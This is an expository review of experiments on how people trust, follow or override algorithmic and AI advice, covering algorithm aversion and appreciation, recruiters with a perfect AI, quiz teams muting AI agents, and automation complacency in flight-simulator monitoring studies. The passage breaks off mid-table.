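People who haven't seen a machine err often prefer its advice to a person's. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) used the judge-advisor design. All participants in an experiment received the same advice, an average of earlier participants' estimates, but the researchers told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. The table shows the average weight of advice (1 would mean adopting the advice outright).

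| Question | Participants | Labeled as an algorithm's | Labeled as human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of a person in a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Next week's chart position of ten songs | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| How one person would rate another as a date | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Weight in the photograph, repeated mostly with students | 102 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

In the repeated experiment, another 52 people could choose their advisor, and 39 chose the algorithm. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers, many from a society for the study of judgment and decision-making, to predict the outcome of the dating experiment. On average, they wrongly expected people to give the human advice more weight.

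The two sets of findings conflict less than their names suggest, because Logg and colleagues' participants, much like Dietvorst and colleagues' control group, received advice without learning whether it was right. To check this, Logg and colleagues reran the control condition of the airline study with 403 people. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the model, and when it was their own, 66% did. So people tend to start out favoring the algorithm, especially over a stranger's estimate, and lose some of that preference when they see it make mistakes.

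Logg and colleagues cite work from the 1990s in which people kept preferring a computer's arguments on logic problems after seeing it err. Expertise also affected how people used advice. When 70 US national security professionals made forecasts in their own field and others, they gave little weight to advice from any source. Their forecasts were about as accurate as laypeople's when the advice was labeled as human, but less accurate when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm, because the laypeople made more use of that advice.

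People can prefer an algorithm's advice and still rely on it far too little. In another experiment, with 671 people, Logg and colleagues told some participants that the advice came from an algorithm that had combined 314 people's estimates, and told others that it came from one person picked at random from the 314. To be as accurate as possible, participants should have adopted the algorithm's estimate outright (a weight of 1) and moved about halfway toward the single person's (a weight of about 0.5). They gave the algorithm more weight than the person, 0.34 compared with 0.24, but the algorithm's weight was further below the ideal.

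Like the participants in Logg and colleagues' experiments, the bookkeeper who has had 300 good answers from her system hasn't seen it fail, though she has seen far more of it than they saw of their algorithm. These experiments suggest that she will give its advice more weight than a colleague's, but less than an excellent advisor deserves. We can't tell from them what effect a long run of apparent successes would have.

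### Average effects across studies

Two large meta-analyses, which pool results from many experiments, reach different conclusions about how people typically react to AI. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) covers 440 results from 76,142 people and finds a slight aversion to AI, with an average Cohen's d (the difference between two group averages, measured in standard deviations) of −0.21. This means that if one person reacts to a human and another to an AI, the first will react more favorably about 56% of the time. The paper describes this aversion as rapidly changing and often an artifact of how researchers study it.

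*AI Aversion or Appreciation?* covers 442 results from 82,078 people. As MIT Sloan explains, coders rated each study on whether AI would seem more capable than a human at the task and whether the task called for a personal touch. People favored AI when it seemed more capable and the task didn't call for a personal touch (d = 0.27). In all other cases, they favored humans (d = −0.50).

A nearly flawless advisor on sales tax would meet both conditions for appreciation. But the coders rated how capable AI seems for a type of task, and participants in the same category may have seen many errors or none. The averages therefore can't show how much the first mistake reduces trust.

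The meta-analyses provide more evidence about attitudes than about reliance. Only 67 of the 440 results in *Not all AI is created equal* came from measures of behavior. In *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, appreciation was stronger when researchers measured attitudes rather than behavior, when each participant saw only one kind of advisor rather than both, and when the AI was a physical robot rather than an intangible algorithm. Aversion was stronger in countries with high levels of education and internet use.

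### A preference for exact answers

People may be averse to algorithms that err partly because they want forecasts to be exactly right. In *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, Dietvorst and Bharti (2020) report nine studies with 4,820 participants in which people showed diminishing sensitivity to error. A small error in an otherwise perfect forecast bothers people more than the same amount added to an already large error.

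This can favor the worse forecaster. Suppose, for example, that a person's displeasure with an error equals the square root of its size. An algorithm that is always off by 4 points would have a displeasure score of 2. A human who is exactly right half the time and off by 10 points the other half would have a larger average error, 5 points, but an average displeasure score of only about 1.6. Someone with these preferences would choose the human. Chicago Booth, the business school where Dietvorst works, describes the result as a willingness to accept more very bad forecasts for a better chance of very good ones.

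On this account, people avoid algorithms mainly where the outcome is hard to predict. No model can forecast a student's career exactly, so even the best one will make visible errors. Many tax questions, however, have a definite answer that a good system can give. The same preference that turns people away from the MBA model would then lead them to use the bookkeeper's system.

In another study by Dietvorst, also described by Chicago Booth, participants who learned that an algorithm usually fell short of their performance goal stuck with human forecasts, even though they believed the algorithm would do better than they would. Dietvorst thinks people treat human judgment as the default and ask whether the algorithm is good enough, when they should ask whether it is better, though a nearly flawless advisor would meet both standards.

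The desire for exact answers can't be the whole explanation, however, because seeing the model err put off some people who still believed it offered the better chance of a perfect forecast. In every condition of the 2015 airline studies that asked about it, people thought the model more likely than the human to be exactly right. Among the participants in Study 3b who expected more exact answers from the model than from themselves, 63% of those who hadn't seen it perform chose it, compared with 55% of those who had.

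### Letting people adjust the forecast

People are much more willing to use a machine they know to be imperfect if they can change its answers a little. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to predict high school students' percentiles on a mathematics test and told them that a model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. In the first study, with 288 participants, 32% chose to use the model when they couldn't change its forecasts. When they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it, and when they could overrule 10 of its 20 forecasts, 73% did.

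In a second study with 816 participants, 47% chose a model they couldn't change. More chose the model when they could adjust its forecasts, and the size of the allowed adjustment hardly mattered. The share was 71% with adjustments of up to 10 percentiles, 71% with up to 5, and 68% with up to 2. Those who could move a forecast by up to 2 percentiles moved it by only 1.33 on average.

In both studies the option to adjust made people more accurate, because more of them used the model. A third study tested whether this would last after people learned how large their errors had been. Most participants continued to use the model in some form. They could then choose a method for a second round of forecasts. Those who made limited adjustments were off by 17.9 percentiles on average, close to the 18.2 of those who left the model alone. People who adjusted freely were off by 20.3, and people who ignored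 the model by 24.5. Participants picked their own method, so differences between the people may have contributed to these results. Having been able to adjust the forecasts also made people more willing to use the model without adjustments. In the second round, 30% of them did so, compared with 12% of those who had been unable to change anything.

People want some control over forecasts whether they come from a machine or a person. In a supplementary study with about 2,000 people, the option to adjust forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share who chose an algorithm's forecasts from 46% to 69%. It also raised the share who chose forecasts by an earlier participant with the same average error, from 21% to 41%. *Interaction Context is Key* (2025), a meta-analysis of 32 experiments on ways to reduce algorithm aversion, finds that such measures work modestly, with an average effect of 0.23.

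Small adjustments carry little risk when the answer is a number and the model is already off by 17.5 percentiles. Changing the answer would be riskier with a nearly flawless advisor on questions with discrete answers. A bookkeeper who doubts a system's answer about whether an expense is deductible can only accept it or reverse it. If the system is nearly always right, most of her reversals would be mistakes unless she had good evidence for them.

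### Do people expect machines to be perfect?

A perfect automation schema would explain why people lose so much trust in a machine after it makes a mistake. The idea implies that people initially expect more of machines than of humans, and then lose more trust in a machine than in a human over a comparable mistake.

Mary Dzindolet and colleagues proposed the schema in 2002, after three experiments in which nearly 275 students looked for a camouflaged soldier in photographs. The students rated automated aids more favorably than human aids, but they were more likely to neglect an automated aid that could have helped them than a human one. The researchers inferred the schema to explain this mismatch.

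Dietvorst and colleagues' data partly support the idea that people expect machines to be perfect and are let down when they err. Control participants in Study 3b expected more exact answers from the model than from themselves, but they still expected only 30.4 out of 50 from the model, compared with 16.7 from themselves. Both expectations fell by about half with experience, to 15.2 for the model among participants who had watched it forecast and to 8.4 for themselves among those who had made their own forecasts. Participants in Study 3a who had watched the model didn't report being let down. When asked how it had performed compared with their expectations, they gave an average answer of 2.99 on a scale from 1 (much worse) to 5 (much better).

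People's extra loss of confidence in the machine is also smaller when the human forecaster is a stranger. In Study 4, average confidence in the model was 0.44 points lower among people who had watched only the model than in the control group, and confidence in the earlier participant was 0.32 points lower among people who had watched only that person. In Study 1, where participants were themselves the human forecasters, the corresponding differences were 0.55 and 0.23. Some of the apparent intolerance of machines may therefore come from people being lenient toward themselves.

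Tobias Rieger and colleagues tested the schema more directly in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema* (2023), using a simulated X-ray task with advice attributed to an AI, a human expert or a human novice. The advice was perfect at first, then contained errors, then became perfect again. Participants trusted the expert most, the AI less and the novice least. Trust fell when the errors appeared and recovered when they stopped, and people were as forgiving of the AI as of the two humans. Rieger and colleagues concluded that people have an *imperfect* automation schema.

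The ranking fits the earlier results better than that conclusion suggests. The human forecasters in Dzindolet's and Dietvorst's studies were ordinary participants, closer to Rieger's novice than to the expert, and people expected more of the machine than of them. So people may have high expectations of machines only when they compare them with non-experts. The finding that people forgave machine and human errors equally is a more serious problem for the schema, which was meant to explain why people penalize machine errors more.

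### What people will pay after one, three or five errors

Most of these studies used simple statistical models. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) used a generative AI tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. The 577 US participants first watched the tool attempt ten diagrams from someone else's instructions and saw it fail on one, three or five of them. They then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward if it succeeded.

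A computer drew a random price for each task, and participants whose bid was at least that high paid the drawn price and used the tool. Under this rule, the best strategy is to bid exactly what using the tool is worth to you. For a risk-neutral person who expects the tool to succeed as often as it did in the demonstration, that value is 50 cents times the observed success rate.

| Failures in ten | Average bid | Risk-neutral value at the observed success rate | Bid as a share of that value |
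|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents | 60% |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents | 69% |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents | 84% |

Bids fell with more failures, as the researchers had predicted, but by only 6 cents between one failure and five, while the risk-neutral value fell by 20 cents. Overreaction to each error would have made bids fall more steeply than the value. Bids were low throughout, and furthest below the value for the most reliable tool.

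There are good reasons to bid less than these values. Success depended on the participants' own instructions, and they may have doubted that they could write good ones. They may also have disliked risk or the effort of writing. And they may have brought in opinions about AI that ten examples could only partly change. The three averages match the bids of a risk-neutral person who started with a belief worth 23 earlier attempts, 9 of them successful, and added the ten new ones:

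bid = 50 cents × (9 + successes seen) ÷ 33

The formula describes only three numbers, and other explanations could fit them as well. But it shows that skeptical people can respond gently to errors through ordinary learning.

Anthis and colleagues also expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more than those on hard ones. Average bids were 23 and 25 cents, a difference that could be chance. An exploratory analysis did find this pattern among people who rarely read or watch anything about AI, when the tool had failed five times.

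No group saw a tool that never failed, so the experiment can't measure the effect of a first error. Extrapolating the formula gives a bid of about 29 cents after ten successes, only 2 cents above the bid after nine. A perfect automation schema would predict a much larger gap between zero failures and one.

### Expert teams that learned which AI to trust

People with relevant skills and repeated experience can make much better use of an imperfect advisor. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players who competed in teams alongside AI agents. The 16 agents answered between 30% and 80% of the questions correctly. In one part of the game, the human players agreed on an answer, saw answers from two agents with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer.

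The humans' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, compared with 59.4% for a randomly picked agent and 81.7% for the teams' final answers. That final accuracy was slightly better than the 77.6% the teams would have scored by always picking the better of their two agents' answers. Underreliance was rare but more common than overreliance. Teams that started out wrong failed to adopt a correct AI answer 3.9% of the time, while teams that started out right switched to a wrong AI answer 1.7% of the time.

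Underreliance rose to 64.5% when one of the agents agreed with the humans' wrong answer. When both agents agreed on a wrong answer, overreliance rose above 10%. Agreement was usually a good guide, but it could make a mistake look confirmed. The agents' confidence scores were of little use, since teams were right only 52.3% of the time when they cited those scores as their reason for revising an answer.

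Another part of the game tested whether teams would let an agent act without their approval. Any player could interrupt a question to answer it, but if that answer was wrong, the team lost points and no one else on it could answer. Teams could "mute" an agent to stop it from interrupting. One agent answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the correct answer was Christ, and its team immediately asked to mute it.

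Teams usually reacted more slowly than this. Gor and colleagues compared the teams' decisions with the best possible ones, given perfect knowledge of how each agent would perform. Teams relied on the agent too much in 73% of cases, muting it too late, usually after it had already made damaging mistakes. They relied on it too little in 18% of cases, muting it too early, but these errors were larger, averaging 9.8 questions in a 20-question round. Eight of the nine teams still scored more points than they would have by never muting.

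The teams' trust was also fairly specific. Muting an agent stopped it from interrupting, but its team still saw its suggestions in the other part of the game and could use them. Teams muted more often on topics where the agents were weak, such as music and spatial reasoning. They also got better at choosing between agents that disagreed, picking the right answer 27.1% of the time at first and 75.0% later. Even the best agent was wrong on about one question in five, so the teams had plenty of errors to learn from.

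## Experiments with an advisor that was always right

Few experiments have included an advisor that made no mistakes, and people didn't always respond the same way. Students who had seen an AI get four questions out of four right usually accepted its fifth answer, even when that answer was false. Professional recruiters who knew that an AI was right more than 99% of the time still overrode it in about 15% of their decisions.

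### Five conversations with an AI

Cameron Jones and colleagues ran the four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* to see how an advisor's record affects how willing people are to follow it. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. One question was whether a billiard ball or the Earth, shrunk to the same size, would have the smoother surface. Students got about half of the questions right, no better than guessing.

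Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an AI model, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. In the first four conversations the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth it always argued against the participant's original answer. Participants with feedback learned the right answer after each conversation. The table shows how many participants adopted the model's answer in the fifth conversation.

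| Experiment | Feedback | AI right in all of the first four | AI right in two | AI right in none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 123 students, unsure of their original answer | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: 128 students, unsure of their original answer | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: 106 students, sure of their original answer and right | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: 97 students, sure of their original answer and right | No | 38% | – | 48% |
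| 4: 140 online participants, sure of their original answer | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |

In Experiment 3 the AI's fifth answer was always wrong, so the percentages measure overreliance. Participants had first answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, but two-thirds of those with feedback abandoned the right answer after an AI with no earlier errors contradicted them. In Experiment 1 the fifth answer was wrong for only some participants. Of the 24 who received a wrong answer from an AI with no earlier errors, 96% accepted it.

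Feedback made people less likely to follow a bad advisor. Without feedback, the AI's record made no clear difference (the gap between 48% and 38% could be chance). But feedback also made people with a good advisor more likely to accept its first mistake. In Experiment 3, 67% accepted it with feedback and 38% without, a difference too large to be chance in groups of about 50. The people with feedback knew that the AI had been right four times out of four, so they had a reason to follow it and no hint that its fifth answer would be wrong.

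Four right answers are weak evidence, since an advisor who tossed a coin would get four such questions right one time in 16. But participants also overestimated their own judgment. Of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence, 45% were wrong, and the feedback had just shown each participant two of their own confident mistakes. It was therefore sensible to defer to an advisor with a clean record, even though the researchers had set up the experiment so that doing so led to wrong answers.

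A clean record did little to raise people's reliance on the AI, because their reliance was high from the start. In Experiment 4, participants adopted the AI's answer in 83% of the first conversations in which it disagreed with them, before it had any record at all. After four right answers the figure was 90%, a difference that could be chance. (A comparison that allows for how often the AI was arguing for the truth gives a clearer rise, from 74% to 90%.)

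Errors had a larger effect. In Experiment 1, when the always-wrong AI disagreed with participants, they adopted its answer 56% of the time in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth. But 61% of this group followed it in the fifth conversation, on a question they were unsure about. Afterward, the group rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, lower than their reliance on it would suggest.

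The bookkeeper might therefore have relied heavily on her AI system from the first day, even without 300 good answers. But five short conversations can't show how a year of use affects someone. The participants also earned nothing for accuracy, and the AI had instructions to be as persuasive as possible, which an ordinary tax system wouldn't have.

In Experiment 4, another 123 people had a human advisor. Across all conversations, including those where the two already agreed, participants ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human advisor's 65% of the time. A perfect record made no clear difference to a human advisor's influence. In the fifth conversation, 51% of participants followed a human who had been right four times, and 45% followed one who had been right twice. For the AI, the figures were 90% and 55%.

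However, the human advisors were ordinary participants, and the researchers told them which answer to defend. About half the time, they had rejected that answer themselves. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's. Even when defending the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the AI. Jones and colleagues suggest that poor explanations may have kept the humans from getting credit for being right. A human expert with a clean record, such as a tax lawyer, might get much more credit.

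The AI, too, was much more persuasive when it could argue. Half of the participants in Experiment 3 had no conversation and saw only a one-line message stating the AI's answer. Among participants who received feedback and whose AI had made no errors, the message changed the minds of 25%, compared with 67% for conversation. So most people kept an answer they were confident in when an advisor that had always been right disagreed without giving reasons.

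### Recruiters who overrode a perfect AI

Dell'Acqua ran an experiment with 181 professional recruiters to test his model, in which a recruiter can skip the effort of checking. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job and decided which applicants were good enough at mathematics to interview. The applications described real people who had taken an international test of adult skills, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. He paid the recruiters their usual hourly rates, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

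The recruiters judged the first four applications alone and the next eight with an AI's recommendations, and received feedback on all twelve. The results come from the last 32 applications, on which they received no feedback. One group had a perfect AI, which simply reported the right decision. Their instructions said it was correct in more than 99% of cases. Two groups had real prediction algorithms, described as correct in about 85% and 75% of cases, and one group had no AI. The table leaves out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check, and its figures for the AI groups are adjusted estimates.

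| | No AI | 75% accurate AI | 85% accurate AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions that matched the AI's | – | 53.1% | 73.9% | 84.9% |
| Recruiters' accuracy | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |

Recruiters with the perfect AI overrode it about five times in 32 decisions, and every override was a mistake. Judging by the group without an AI, they would have made about nine mistakes on their own, so the advice removed slightly less than half of their errors.

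They also kept reading applications that they had little reason to read. Compared with recruiters who had no AI, they spent only 1.4 seconds less on each application, a difference that could be due to chance, and opened about as many sections. If seeing an AI get eight out of eight right had made them complacent, we would expect a much larger drop in effort.

Experience didn't help recruiters who had the perfect AI. Those who reported considerable experience in hiring were right 84% of the time, and the others 87%. Among those who had worked with AI advice in recruiting before, accuracy was 81%, compared with 86% for the rest. These figures are rough because only about 16 recruiters in the perfect-AI group had used such advice before. Dell'Acqua's explanation is that experienced recruiters were more inclined to think for themselves. The same habit seemed to help with the 75% accurate AI,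 since experienced recruiters gained about 3 percentage points from having the AI and the others almost nothing. The national security professionals in Logg, Minson and Moore's forecasting study also relied too little on good advice from an algorithm.

The experiment doesn't show why recruiters overrode an AI they had every reason to believe. The recruiters had answered an advertisement for help in selecting the best candidates, and people hired for their judgment may feel they are being paid to do more than agree with every recommendation. They also couldn't learn from their overrides, because the feedback stopped before the last 32 applications. It may also have mattered that the AI didn't converse with the recruiters or argue for its recommendations, which makes their situation closer to that of Jones's participants who saw a one-line message.

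### Whether a better AI made recruiters worse

The comparison between the two imperfect AIs has attracted more attention than the results for the perfect one. Recruiters with the 75% accurate AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% accurate AI, and were 1 percentage point more accurate. Dell'Acqua concluded that people with a better AI were "falling asleep at the wheel".

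The evidence on effort is much stronger than the evidence on accuracy. A difference in accuracy of 1 point or more would arise by chance about half the time if the two AIs helped their users equally. Dell'Acqua also scored recruiters on a scale from 1 to 10 that gave more credit for confident right answers and less for confident wrong ones. On that scale, the group with the weaker AI scored 0.21 points higher, a difference of borderline statistical significance. This group's lead in accuracy over recruiters without an AI was 3.3 points in the first half of the 32 applications and 3.1 in the second, so it did not grow, although Dell'Acqua writes that the group learned to work with its AI and improved.

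Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, objected that recruiters with the 85% accurate AI reached only 74.4% accuracy because they sometimes overrode it, when they would have reached 85% by always accepting its answers. In his view, they relied on the AI too little, and firms should take people out of such simple prediction tasks. He was responding to a passage in *Co-Intelligence*, where Ethan Mollick wrote that recruiters with the high-quality AI made worse decisions than recruiters with no AI. The table shows that they did slightly better.

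Collins also pointed out that the instructions differed in more than the percentages. The instructions described the better AI as having performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and the weaker one as having performed "well" and made "some". He suspects that some of these words had an effect and that the percentages had none. If so, a firm could keep the better AI and describe it more modestly. He proposed repeating the experiment with the phrases in different combinations, and guessed that the difference in time would reappear but the difference in accuracy would not.

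The figures for the weaker AI are also hard to explain. A recruiter who was right 72% of the time without seeing the AI's advice, and whose mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, would agree with a 75% accurate AI on about 61% of applicants. The recruiters who saw the advice agreed with it on only 53%. To have also been right 75.4% of the time, they must have rejected about 95% of the AI's wrong recommendations, although they had trouble judging the applicants on their own. This is another reason to wait for a replication before concluding that a worse AI leads to better decisions.

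### After the first mistake

Researchers know less about how people behave after a perfect advisor's first mistake than about whether they accept the mistake. Jones's experiments ended with the fifth conversation, and Dell'Acqua's perfect AI never made a mistake. The most direct evidence comes from Rieger and colleagues' X-ray experiment, in which people lost trust when perfect advice became faulty but regained it once the errors stopped.

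Rieger's participants forgave the AI as readily as they forgave people, but automation researchers have often described a harsher reaction to machine errors, in line with the perfect automation schema. *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human's trustworthiness* (2023) cites earlier work showing that a single error significantly lowers later trust in a machine. According to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025), people often underestimate how reliable an imperfect aid is. *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* (2024) suggests that people may expect so much of machines at first because they focus on what they could gain from trusting them.

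The reaction may also depend on the kind of mistake. In 2007 Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley compared perfect automation with systems prone to either false alarms or misses. According to *A Process Model of Trust in Automation*, by Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton, false alarms made people less willing both to act on an alarm and to trust the system when it gave none. Misses had only the second effect. For the bookkeeper, a false alarm would be a warning about a deduction that turns out to be fine, and a miss would be a problem the AI system failed to mention, which she might never discover.

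People have little reason to adjust to errors that barely inconvenience them. Zuniga and colleagues had 60 students operate a simulated drill while an alarm signaled when a cart was ready in another window. They compared four alarm systems that were equally good at distinguishing ready carts from others but had false-alarm rates between 3% and 15%. The students responded to about 97% of alarms overall, and the rate didn't differ significantly between the systems. Responding to a false alarm took only a brief look at the other window.

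Reported trust can also be slow to follow changes in a machine's reliability. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (2024), participants' trust did not detectably change between blocks of trials, whether the automation improved or worsened. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (2025), participants received immediate feedback on their own performance, and trust fell in both groups without tracking the automation's reliability. Jones's participants adapted much faster, probably because they learned after each conversation whether the advisor had been right.

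Failures may affect trust more than successes do. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI helped detect and correct a human expert's mistakes. People lost trust in the expert after a mistake, but gave the AI little or no credit for its help.

### When people improve on a stronger machine

A person working with an advisor that is never wrong can at best match its accuracy. When the advisor is more accurate than the person but sometimes wrong, the two together could outperform it, but in experiments they usually haven't.

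*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, which is similar to Cohen's d. On average, people with an AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23).

The outcome depended strongly on whether people or the AI did better alone. The combination beat both when people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (g = −0.54). In one pair of experiments, the AI was 73% accurate at both tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was still less accurate than the AI alone. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the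 AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves over the machine.

These experiments predate most research on today's chatbots, but some newer results look similar. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Goh and colleagues in which physicians scored 74% on diagnostic reasoning without GPT-4 and 76% with it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In the earlier face-matching studies reviewed in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, people using an AI were never more accurate than the AI. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* notes that a person whose AI is more accurate can improve by always following it. That raises the question of why a person should be involved at all, unless for legal or ethical reasons.

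The average may be pessimistic because the experiments gave people little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reviewed the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that only ten included feedback on the right answers. A typical study had one session of 30 trials and no practice. With feedback, people working with AI were estimated to do slightly better than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = 0.12). Without feedback, they were estimated to do worse (g = −0.17), though neither estimate was clearly different from zero.

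Feedback seemed to matter most when the AI also explained its answers. Studies with explanations but no feedback had a clearly negative result (g = −0.31), while those with both had a positive but uncertain one (g = 0.30). Berger and colleagues caution that none of the studies deliberately varied feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain these results.

Their conclusion can be reconciled with Jones's third experiment, where people with feedback were more likely to accept a good advisor's first mistake. Feedback on an imperfect AI can teach people which kinds of answers to doubt, but an AI that has been right every time gives them no failures to learn from, so they can only learn to follow it.

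*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) proves in a model that a person and an AI can do better together than either alone only when the AI is good enough to help the person but not yet good enough to replace them. This range of ability narrows as the person's information overlaps more with the AI's, and it may not exist at all. Above it, the AI alone gives better results, because the person misuses its advice. A bookkeeper who knows something about a client that she hasn't told the AI may therefore still improve its answer, while one who has only the same documents and rules probably can't.

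*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) reports a case where human judgment did improve the results. In a stock management task, participants who made the final decision after seeing a language model's recommendation scored about 10% higher than the better of two alternatives, which were letting the model decide and having a person decide without it. All three setups also used a conventional optimization method.

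Another approach is to combine judgments that people and machines make separately, so nobody has to decide when to override the AI. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses for over 2,100 written cases. Groups that included both medical professionals and AI systems were more accurate than either kind alone, because people and machines tended to make different mistakes. The benefit would shrink as the AI approached perfection, because the human diagnoses would have fewer machine errors to correct.

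## Monitoring experiments with rare or silent errors

Participants in an advice experiment must answer a question on every trial, but a person supervising a machine may have nothing to decide for an hour. If the machine then fails and no alarm sounds, the supervisor must first notice that something is wrong. The bookkeeper is somewhere between the two, because she chooses when to consult her AI system but its wrong answers look just like its right ones.

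Human factors researchers studied this problem in the laboratory because accident reports often blamed complacent pilots, although there was no agreed way to measure complacency. *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction* (Prinzel, 2002) describes an early experiment that found little sign of complacency. Thackray and Touchstone had people watch simulated air traffic for two hours with an aid that warned of possible collisions. The aid failed twice, once early and once late, and people responded faster to the second failure.

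### Watching gauges while flying

Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh suspected that those participants had too little else to do. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people operate a flight simulator on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, describe the task in a report on 24 participants:

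1. The participant used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the center of one window. In another window, they pumped fuel between tanks to keep the two main tanks at a set level.
2. A third window showed four gauges with wavering pointers. Sixteen times in every ten minutes, a pointer shifted away from the middle of its gauge, which represented a malfunction.
3. The automation usually caught the malfunction. A red light came on, and the computer corrected the fault in four seconds.
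4. When the automation missed a malfunction, a green "OK" light stayed on. The participant had to notice the pointer and press a key. After ten seconds the fault cleared by itself, and the chance to catch it was gone.

The participants knew that the automation wasn't completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed. But they also had instructions to focus on the target and the fuel.

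The automation caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every ten-minute block (87.5%) for half of the constant-reliability group and 9 (56.25%) for the other half. For the variable-reliability group, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. The groups performed about equally well at first but diverged after about 20 minutes. In the 1993 experiment, people with variable automation detected about 82% of its failures on average, compared with about 33% for people with constant automation.

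Whether the automation's constant reliability was high or low made no clear difference. People who had to catch seven failures in every block missed about as large a share of them as people who had to catch two. The hazard seemed to come from the automation's steadiness, not from a good record. Parasuraman and his coauthors drew on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment", in which people form an impression of something when they first meet it and stop reconsidering that impression if the thing keeps behaving the same way. But the 1992 experiment spread only 24 people over the different schedules, so it could easily have failed to detect a real difference between good and bad automation.

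Even when people miss the same share of failures, fewer malfunctions go uncorrected with the better automation. Someone who misses two-thirds of the failures leaves about 1.3 malfunctions per block uncorrected with the better automation and 4.7 with the worse.

People caught nearly all of the failures when their only task was to watch the gauges, which may explain why Thackray and Touchstone found so little complacency. The gauges' position doesn't fully explain why people missed more failures when they had other tasks. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman moved the gauges to the center of the screen in a 1997 replication, and people with constant automation still monitored them poorly, according to Prinzel.

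### One failure in a long record

Automation that misses one malfunction in eight is far from flawless. Parasuraman and colleagues thought complacency could also limit performance when automation was 99% to 100% reliable, but they hadn't tested this.

In 1996, Molloy and Parasuraman tested people with automation that failed only once in a session. People were worse at catching this single failure when they had to fly the simulator at the same time. When they had the full set of tasks, they were also more likely to miss it late in the session than early.

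*Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) reports two studies in which people flew a simulator by hand and watched several displays for failures. At realistic levels of reliability, people monitored very poorly. The more reliable the system was, the more they trusted it and the fewer failures they caught. Their monitoring also got worse as they gained experience with the system, and it was worst on displays that took more thought to read. Compared with the gauge experiment, these results better fit the view that a good record is itself a hazard.

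*The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity* (Bailey, 2004) also found that people who reported more trust in the automation monitored it less well. This seems to contradict the older result that Lee and See cite, in which people who scored high on a complacency scale caught more failures. Trust in a particular machine may predict monitoring better than a general attitude to machines, but two findings aren't enough to establish this.

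Experiments with a single failure are realistic, but a whole session shows only whether one participant caught one failure. An experimenter needs about 90 people in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a detection rate of 50% from one of 70%. Researchers therefore mostly use machines that fail often, as in advice experiments.

### Errors of omission and commission

The automation in the gauge experiment corrected faults by itself, but some aids only give warnings and instructions. People who use such an aid may make an error of omission, where they fail to act because it gave no warning, or an error of commission, where they follow a wrong instruction.

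In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka measured both kinds of error in 80 students who operated a flight simulator. The students kept a target centered, watched gauges and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half also had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six. Students with the aid knew that it could be wrong and that the gauges and map never were.

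| Average per person | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Misses among the 6 events it failed to announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | – |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

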